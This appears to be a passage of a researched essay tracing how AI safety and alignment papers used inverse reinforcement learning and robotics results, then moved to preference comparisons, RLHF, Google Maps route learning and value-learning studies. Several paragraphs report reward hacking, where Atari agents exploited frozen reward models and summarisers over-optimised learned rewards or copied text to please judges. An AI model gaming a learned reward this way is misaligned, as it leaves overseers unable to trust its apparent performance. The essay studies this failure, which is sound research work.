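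A program that learned the hidden score would not have this problem. Leike and colleagues listed IRL, learning from demonstrations and learning from human feedback as ways to learn it, citing Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues, and Christiano and colleagues. They presented these methods as research directions, not as proof that the problem was nearly solved. The methods still had to work on larger and more varied problems, and with less data.

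Leike and colleagues cited the 2010 helicopter paper in a different part of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, on how a machine can explore without doing damage. They gave it as an example of imitation learning, which might keep a program close to situations that a person has already shown to be safe. This description fits the helicopter work better than the one by Taylor and colleagues, who credited the flights to IRL.

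### Demonstrations as a head start

Demonstrations soon returned as a supplement to comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained a program to imitate an expert player, then improved it with comparisons. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a beginner can wander for a long time without scoring. Across the nine games tested, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

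The program beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and beat human play in Pong and Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues presented this as the advantage over learning from demonstrations alone, since even a perfect imitator cannot play much better than the person it copies. They cited the main IRL papers from 2000, 2004 and 2008, partly as precursors to their work. In some experiments, the reward model learned automatically to rate the expert's play above the program's early attempts, which they noted is closely related to a form of IRL. But they did not cite the helicopter flights or the taxi predictions as successes.

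They also tested directly whether the learned reward matched the true one, which nobody could do with a human pilot. Atari games have a score, so they could plot the learned reward against it. The two agreed reasonably well in most games when a computer had generated the comparisons from the score. They did not agree in Montezuma's Revenge when humans made the comparisons, partly because people disliked seeing the character die, which doesn't lower the score.

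Ibarz and colleagues got worse results when they tested transfer. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new programs on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their real scores collapsed. Finn and colleagues had seen a similar weakness when they froze the learned cost function of their almond-pouring robot. In the games, the cheating persisted only with frozen models, because a judge who is still watching can mark it as bad. That is reassuring for a video game, but it means the model had not learned a reward that could safely be used to train a new program.

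### Cats and dogs instead of helicopters

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, is the clearest case of the change, because it argues openly that machines can learn what people want. Its first assumption is that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. In support, the paper points out that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning has succeeded with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. It does not cite the helicopter research at this point, where one might have expected it.

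The new analogy also has a weakness, because people often disagree about what someone wants. They agree almost perfectly about which animals are cats, so a programmer can check those labels. The paper says that success is not guaranteed, and it sets aside the question of whose preferences a machine should follow.

The paper cites Abbeel and Ng (2004) and guided cost learning as examples of imitation, which it considers unlikely to remain competitive, partly because demonstrations have to come from experts and partly because actions reveal little of the thinking behind them. For example, a person may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field, and none of their visible actions would show it.

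The paper has a separate section on IRL, which it treats as a type of reward modelling that uses behaviour as feedback. It objects that many rewards fit the same behaviour, which is an old problem, and that acting is a slow way to communicate. Asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

The paper still uses robots as evidence on one point. It calls exploitation of a flawed reward perhaps the greatest weakness of its approach, then cites a few cases in which programs had learned well from a learned reward, in grid worlds, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. One of the citations for simulated bodies is to Ho and Ermon's imitation method, which Ibarz and colleagues class as a form of IRL. A small part of the evidence therefore still came from IRL, though not from its famous robots.

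IRL was also used in a new way, to describe the goals a machine appears to have. A program may behave as though it had a different reward from the one it was trained on, perhaps because its training stopped too early. The paper defines this gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward that a perfect IRL method would infer from the program's behaviour.

### From moving bodies to written answers

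The next papers applied the method to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that people often express complex information about values in language. They described earlier reward learning with modern neural networks as limited to fairly simple simulated environments, and did not include IRL in that history.

They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a piece of text. After 5,000 such choices, judges preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases when the aim was a positive tone, and in 86% when it was vivid description. To stop the model drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

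reward = score − β × log(new probability / original probability).

For news summaries, β was 0.1. If training makes a summary 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went further in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collecting more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of cases, judges preferred their smaller model's summaries to the ones the posts' writers had supplied. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Their larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on news summaries. This is better evidence of transfer for written work than the robot experiments had given for movement, although both tasks are summarising and judges can check the summaries against the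 article.

As Stiennon and colleagues trained their model harder against a fixed reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less. They noted that researchers had seen the same failure with learned rewards in robotics, citing a paper by Cabi and colleagues. Their argument mentions neither IRL nor any robot success.

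Driving was also used to make a different argument than before. Abbeel and Ng had chosen it in 2004 as a task to learn from demonstrations because nobody could write down the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used it to illustrate the danger of copying people, suggesting that imitating human drivers may be much less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general written requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They traced it to work on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and 2018.

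| Text | IRL or robotics work cited | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Ng and Russell's 2000 paper; guided cost learning | Contrast; related work |
| Everitt's slides (2017) | Helicopter flight | An item beside human preferences |
| Leike and colleagues (2017) | The main IRL papers; the 2010 helicopter paper | Possible remedies; safe exploration |
| Ibarz and colleagues (2018) | The main IRL papers | Ancestry and contrast |
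| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) | The main IRL papers; guided cost learning; simulated bodies | Contrast; evidence only for the simulated bodies |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | None in the account of earlier work | Not used |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | One robotics paper | Evidence of a failure |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Simulated robots trained on comparisons | Ancestry |

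### Why the robot successes dropped out

Preference comparisons may have replaced the robot citations by supplying their own proof of concept. This explanation fits 2018 well, because by then anyone who wanted to show that a program could learn from a learned reward could cite the previous year's experiments, which used human judges and had a true reward to check against. But it does not explain why the 2017 paper left out the helicopter, since the new method had no record yet. Christiano and colleagues needed IRL there as a contrast, and citing a famous IRL success would not have helped them make it.

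The move to language tasks was probably not the main reason the role of robot citations changed, because the change was already visible in 2018, when the experiments were still about games. Language more likely explains why papers then stopped mentioning IRL even as a contrast. They compared their methods with imitation, but researchers who train a model on human-written summaries call that supervised learning. Robots were still relevant to work on language, since Stiennon and colleagues used a robot example when explaining a failure.

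IRL's own results probably mattered as well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that researchers had tried leading IRL methods on Atari games the year before, and that the methods failed even with nearly optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Atari had become a standard test for this kind of work, and IRL had little success there to cite. The same paper also objects that learning from comparisons takes thousands of human answers.

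These papers are not independent, so the pattern should not carry too much weight. Dario Amodei worked on the papers led by Christiano, Ibarz, Ziegler and Stiennon. Jan Leike worked on the first two, on the gridworlds paper and on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The reading habits of a few people could account for much of the pattern. The change was also smaller than it may appear, because even in 2016 the safety papers had cited robots mainly as evidence about imitation and exploration.

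### Old caveats in a new form

Two of the caveats about the robot work largely disappeared. The first was that engineers had to choose the features. The Atari reward models worked from screen images and the language models worked from text, so nobody had to list in advance what might matter. In the usual version of some simulated robot tasks, a run also ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal. Christiano and colleagues replaced this early ending with a penalty that the program had to discover.

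Some IRL work on robots still used hand-chosen features. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) built the reward as a weighted sum over types of terrain. They describe a robot that learns from demonstrations on grass, dirt and road and later encounters water. Ziebart's method leaves the weight for water at its initial value, so the robot may drive into it. Ellis and colleagues instead gave uncertain terrain the lowest available weight. In simulation, their robot avoided the dangerous ground completely in two of three test scenarios.

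Preference comparisons also removed the need for an expert, at least for tasks that an ordinary person can judge. A contractor who could not make a robot do a backflip could still recognise one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes this its second assumption, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

Human error was a problem again, now in judgements instead of actions. The assumption that 10% of answers are random allows for slips, much as combining several flights had allowed for a pilot's drift, but it doesn't correct mistakes that people make consistently. In some Atari games, judges favoured clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, because they wanted to encourage it. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", in which the program repeated the same useless movement.

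In a more troubling case, Ziegler and colleagues told their judges to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. After training on 60,000 answers, their model copied 71% of its summary sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Copying does keep a summary accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were checking for copied text because it was quick. More answers from such judges would have reinforced the copying.

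Closer supervision helped. Stiennon and colleagues trained their judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. When choosing between two summaries, the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Some bias toward longer summaries remained. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

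This remedy works when the researchers know what a good answer looks like. For tasks too difficult for a person to judge, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes using machines trained on easier tasks to help with the judging. To help a person judge a machine-written novel, one assistant might summarise the plot and another might check the grammar. It was an open question whether small errors would grow as each generation of assistants helped to train the next. Better assistance would also not settle disagreements between the judges. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly easy to say what makes a good summary, but they doubted that researchers' own judgements should be the standard where people disagree about what is good.

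## Later retellings and new inverse reinforcement learning results, 2019 to 2026

Work on IRL continued after safety researchers turned to preference comparisons. Popular books explained IRL to general readers, and Google used it to recommend routes. A study of simulated drivers revived the argument that learning from behaviour can give machines human values. By 2025, some researchers were describing the training of chatbots as a kind of IRL.

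### Books and talks for general readers

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued for machines that learn human preferences. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, he came to IRL while trying to explain how a cricket walks. He first needed to know what reward the cricket seemed to get from walking properly. A program can start with many possible reward functions and adjust its estimate until it predicts the cricket's steps. It can then use the same reward to predict what the cricket will do in new situations.

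A cricket, like an expert pilot, is a favourable case for inverse reinforcement learning, because natural selection has had a long time to make its gait efficient. Applying an inferred reward to new situations is still risky. In the corridor of four rooms, three different rewards predicted every walk correctly until someone locked a door.

For people, the summary's example is a personal assistant that notices whether its owner prefers a window or an aisle seat. Suppose the owner takes the aisle on ten short flights. She may like aisle seats, or may just want to get off quickly. On an overnight flight, getting off quickly hardly matters, and she might prefer a window to lean against. Russell's answer is cooperative IRL, in which the assistant remains unsure what she wants and can ask her.

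Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports the book's main argument, that machines will stay safe if they try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those are. The helicopter flights provide little support for that claim, since their controller had a fixed reward and no reason to consult anyone about it.

Russell's talks took the same approach. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he defines IRL in one sentence and moves on to the cooperative version. A slide on the off-switch problem lists as a theorem that the robot is "provably beneficial". The slides also suggest that a robot could learn about people's preferences without a demonstration, because people have long acted on those preferences and the present state of the world reflects some of them. For example, if a vase in a busy room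 is still intact, the people there have probably been careful to walk around it, so a robot that knows nothing else about them should leave it alone.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers IRL within a wider history of machine learning. The 80,000 Hours podcast promoted its interview with Christian about the book using ten "Hollywood-worthy stories", including that of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988. ALVINN learned to imitate a human driver and did not infer a reward. It is good evidence that a machine can learn a skill from a person, but it has even less bearing on human values than the helicopter does.

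### A reward for every road

The largest test of IRL on real people's behaviour is Google's *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues. It applies the approach of the Pittsburgh taxi study to roads around the world, using about 200 million states, each a road segment. The researchers trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation and tested on 10 million more from different dates.

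At this scale, the main difficulty is computing time. Ziebart's maximum entropy method is slow because it adds up the probabilities of all possible routes to a destination. Maximum margin planning needs only the single best route, which a computer can find quickly, but it works poorly with noisy human data. Barnes and colleagues combined the two. Their program gives every option a probability for the first H road segments, as Ziebart's does, and then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there.

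When H is zero, the new method is essentially maximum margin planning, and when H is infinite, it is the maximum entropy method. An H of 10 worked best, giving slightly more accurate routes than the maximum entropy method and training 70% faster. The researchers suggest that drivers may also consider all the nearby options and approximate the rest, but the evidence for this is thin. In nine test cities, the new method matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the maximum entropy method, and the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.122, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

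The gain over hand-written rules was much larger. The table gives the worldwide results for driving. An exact match means the recommended route was identical to the driver's. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two ten-segment routes that share eight segments have an overlap of 8/12, or 67%.

| Method | Exact matches | Average overlap |
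| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The paper reports 15.9% more exact matches than with the hand-tuned rules, and 24.1% more for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested in a smaller area. These gains are substantial for such a widely used product, although the recommended route still differed from the driver's about half the time.

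The project also supports one of Russell's original reasons for wanting a reward instead of a policy. A policy for a road network has to specify what to do on every road for every possible destination, while a reward needs just one number for each move from one road segment to the next. Google can calculate these numbers in advance, store them and use an ordinary search program to find the best route to anywhere. The reward therefore transfers, but only to new trips on the same roads. The researchers trained a separate reward for each region, and the rewards did worse when tested outside their own regions.

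### What the learned numbers represent

Barnes and colleagues introduce the task as learning travellers' "latent preferences", which trade off factors such as traffic, hills, safety and scenery. They name more mundane road features, including predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Much of the improvement came from a part of the model that uses none of these features. It has a separate adjustable parameter for every permitted move from one road segment to the next, 360 million in all.

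In the nine test cities, a weighted sum of features matched 45.5% of driving routes exactly. A model with a separate number for each move matched 49.3%, and combining it with a neural network raised this to 50.3%. A number attached to one spot on the map can record that drivers like going that way, but not a reason that would apply to a similar road elsewhere.

Sometimes the reward learned for a road has nothing to do with whether drivers like it. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a street as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned rules therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The program learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the map error and improved the recommended route. Similarly, the helicopter's reward included a running total of past errors to correct a fault elsewhere in the system.

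Two further details make it hard to treat the result as a measurement of what drivers value. First, the researchers started every learned model from the hand-tuned penalties, so some of the final reward may be the engineers' own judgement. Second, all the trips came from people who could see the app's directions. A driver who follows the suggested route may prefer it, or may not want to think about the alternatives. If many drivers follow it for the second reason, the program learns partly from Google's earlier recommendations.

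The researchers acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same routes, and that their program will learn some rewards "which do not reflect users' true latent preferences". Their test measured prediction, and they had no true reward to compare with the learned one. In their introduction, they cite the robotics work, including the parking lot study, only as one of several areas of IRL research.

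### An encyclopaedia's proof of concept

In August 2025, Wikipedia's article on value learning made the proof-of-concept argument more directly than any of the safety papers of 2016 and 2017 had. It described a new method for learning human values from behaviour "without relying on predefined models or external annotations". It said a demonstration with route choices confirmed that such learning can capture complex preferences, "supporting the feasibility of value-aligned AI in applied settings".

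The article cites a chapter by Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues (2025), *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its abstract is more restrained than the article, and claims only that the learned value systems are "coherent with observed route choices". Those choices came from simulated drivers. In the notes, the researchers explain that they took 100 pairs of starting points and destinations from real trips, but used a program to generate the routes between them. They also defined the values in advance, since their method requires the values to be known, and they refer readers to other methods for cases where they are not.

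A longer follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more fully and divides the problem into two parts. The first is to learn what each value means in a particular setting, from comparisons such as "this route is more sustainable than that one". The second is to learn how much weight each person gives each value, by applying IRL to that person's choices.

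They illustrate the second part with two routes. The road through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the routes

2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4,

and takes the motorway. Someone who saw this choice and assumed that drivers act only on their most important value would conclude that sustainability came first.

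### Perfect routes from the wrong weights

The main experiment used a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai and three values. Sustainability meant low fuel use, efficiency meant a short travel time, and comfort meant avoiding fast roads. The program learned these meanings almost perfectly, but the task was easy because its only inputs were fuel use, travel time and discomfort, so each value matched one input exactly. Learning a meaning of sustainability that also covers noise, or of comfort that includes a smooth road surface, would require different inputs.

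Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then simulated ten drivers with known weights and had the program infer the weights from their behaviour. They gave it each driver's complete policy instead of a sample of trips, so a shortage of data could not explain any errors. The table shows four of the drivers. The last column gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of routes that the learned weights ranked correctly.

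| Real weights: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The program reproduced the routes of all ten drivers exactly, apart from ties. Yet it concluded that the second driver, who did not care about sustainability at all, gave it about 15% of the total weight. The researchers explain that fast roads also save fuel on this map, so a concern for speed looks much like a concern for saving fuel.

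The error would matter when one route uses less fuel but takes longer than another. Suppose two new routes both score 3 for discomfort, where lower scores are better. The first scores 6 for fuel and 2 for time, and the second scores 2 for fuel and 3 for time. With the second driver's real weights, the totals are 2.33 and 3.00, so the driver wants the first route. With the learned weights, they are about 3.00 and 2.85, so the program would recommend the second.

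In another experiment, a simulated firefighter balanced professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives even at great personal risk), and the program did recover the weights, to within 0.002. But the firefighter made random choices according to the same mathematical rule that the program assumed. A real firefighter would not, and even a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to a badly wrong reward.

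These experiments therefore achieved matching and, within the same simulated worlds, predicted well which behaviour an agent would prefer. Recovery succeeded for the firefighter but partly failed for the drivers, although every driver acted perfectly on a weighted sum of three known values. The experiments did not test transfer to a different city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that it is unclear how far their results extend to real data, and that experiments with real sequences of decisions "are yet to be carried out". They also assume that everyone agrees on what each value means, which they say may not hold in a multicultural society.

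Wikipedia's conclusion thus goes well beyond the evidence. The study is useful for a different reason, as one of the few in which researchers could see a program copy behaviour perfectly and still get the values wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of this field, distinguishes between evidence from actual transport applications, methods borrowed from other fields, and emerging proposals. The same distinction would have helped here, since a test on generated routes can show that a method is worth trying on people but not that it works on them.

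### Chatbot training as a form of IRL

The list of IRL successes has also grown much longer because chatbot training has been redescribed as IRL. In their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Only the reward is missing, because no formula scores how helpful an answer is. Training a chatbot then involves inferring a reward from human data, as in IRL. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements, "can be viewed" as an IRL method.

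They include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. In a simplified version, suppose that a model chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, just as Ziebart's drivers chose routes. The model's probabilities then reveal its implied rewards. If it gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 20%, the difference in reward is ln(60/20), or about 1.1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 75%. DPO adjusts the model's probabilities until these predictions fit people's actual choices. (The full method measures each probability against the one that the model gave before this training.)

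Calling RLHF a form of IRL is reasonable if choosing between two answers counts as behaviour, since both methods infer a reward from what people do. But the description is rather loose. Sun and van der Schaar classify methods by the data they need, and their table lists IRL, which learns from demonstrations, separately from RLHF. The broader definition makes the 2020 work on summaries an IRL success, but it does not add to what that work showed about people's values.

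One of the helicopter's difficulties disappears with text. The Stanford team needed flight data to learn what each movement of the controls would do, whereas the effect of adding a token to a sentence is completely predictable. A language model can therefore practise freely, which matters because mistakes accumulate in a program that only copies. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem by which the expected number of mistakes in such a program can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the learner can practise and have an expert correct it, the number grows only in proportion to the steps. A text ten times as long could then have 100 times as many mistakes if the program only copies, but ten times as many if it practises with correction.

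The survey argues that the order in which a reward model ranks answers matters more than the exact scores, at least when the system produces several answers and picks the best. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 100. For decisions that involve risk, however, the sizes of the scores matter. An even chance of the best or worst outcome is worth the same as a certain middle outcome under the first set of scores, but about 25 times as much under the second. A reward model that is good enough to choose a reply may therefore be a poor guide to which gambles someone would want to take.

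Sun and van der Schaar also use "alignment" in a narrower sense, interchangeably with "post-training", by which they mean optimising a model to gain specific capabilities. Success in this sense need not involve human values. One of their main examples is mathematical reasoning, where the reward may come from a rule that checks the answer.

In their introduction, they credit reinforcement learning with successes in Atari games and Go, and do not cite work on helicopters, cars or navigation systems. They later mention ALVINN, a driving system, as a case where the goal was hard to write as a reward, and add that acrobatic movements are easier to demonstrate than to describe. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had given much the same reason for learning from a driver.
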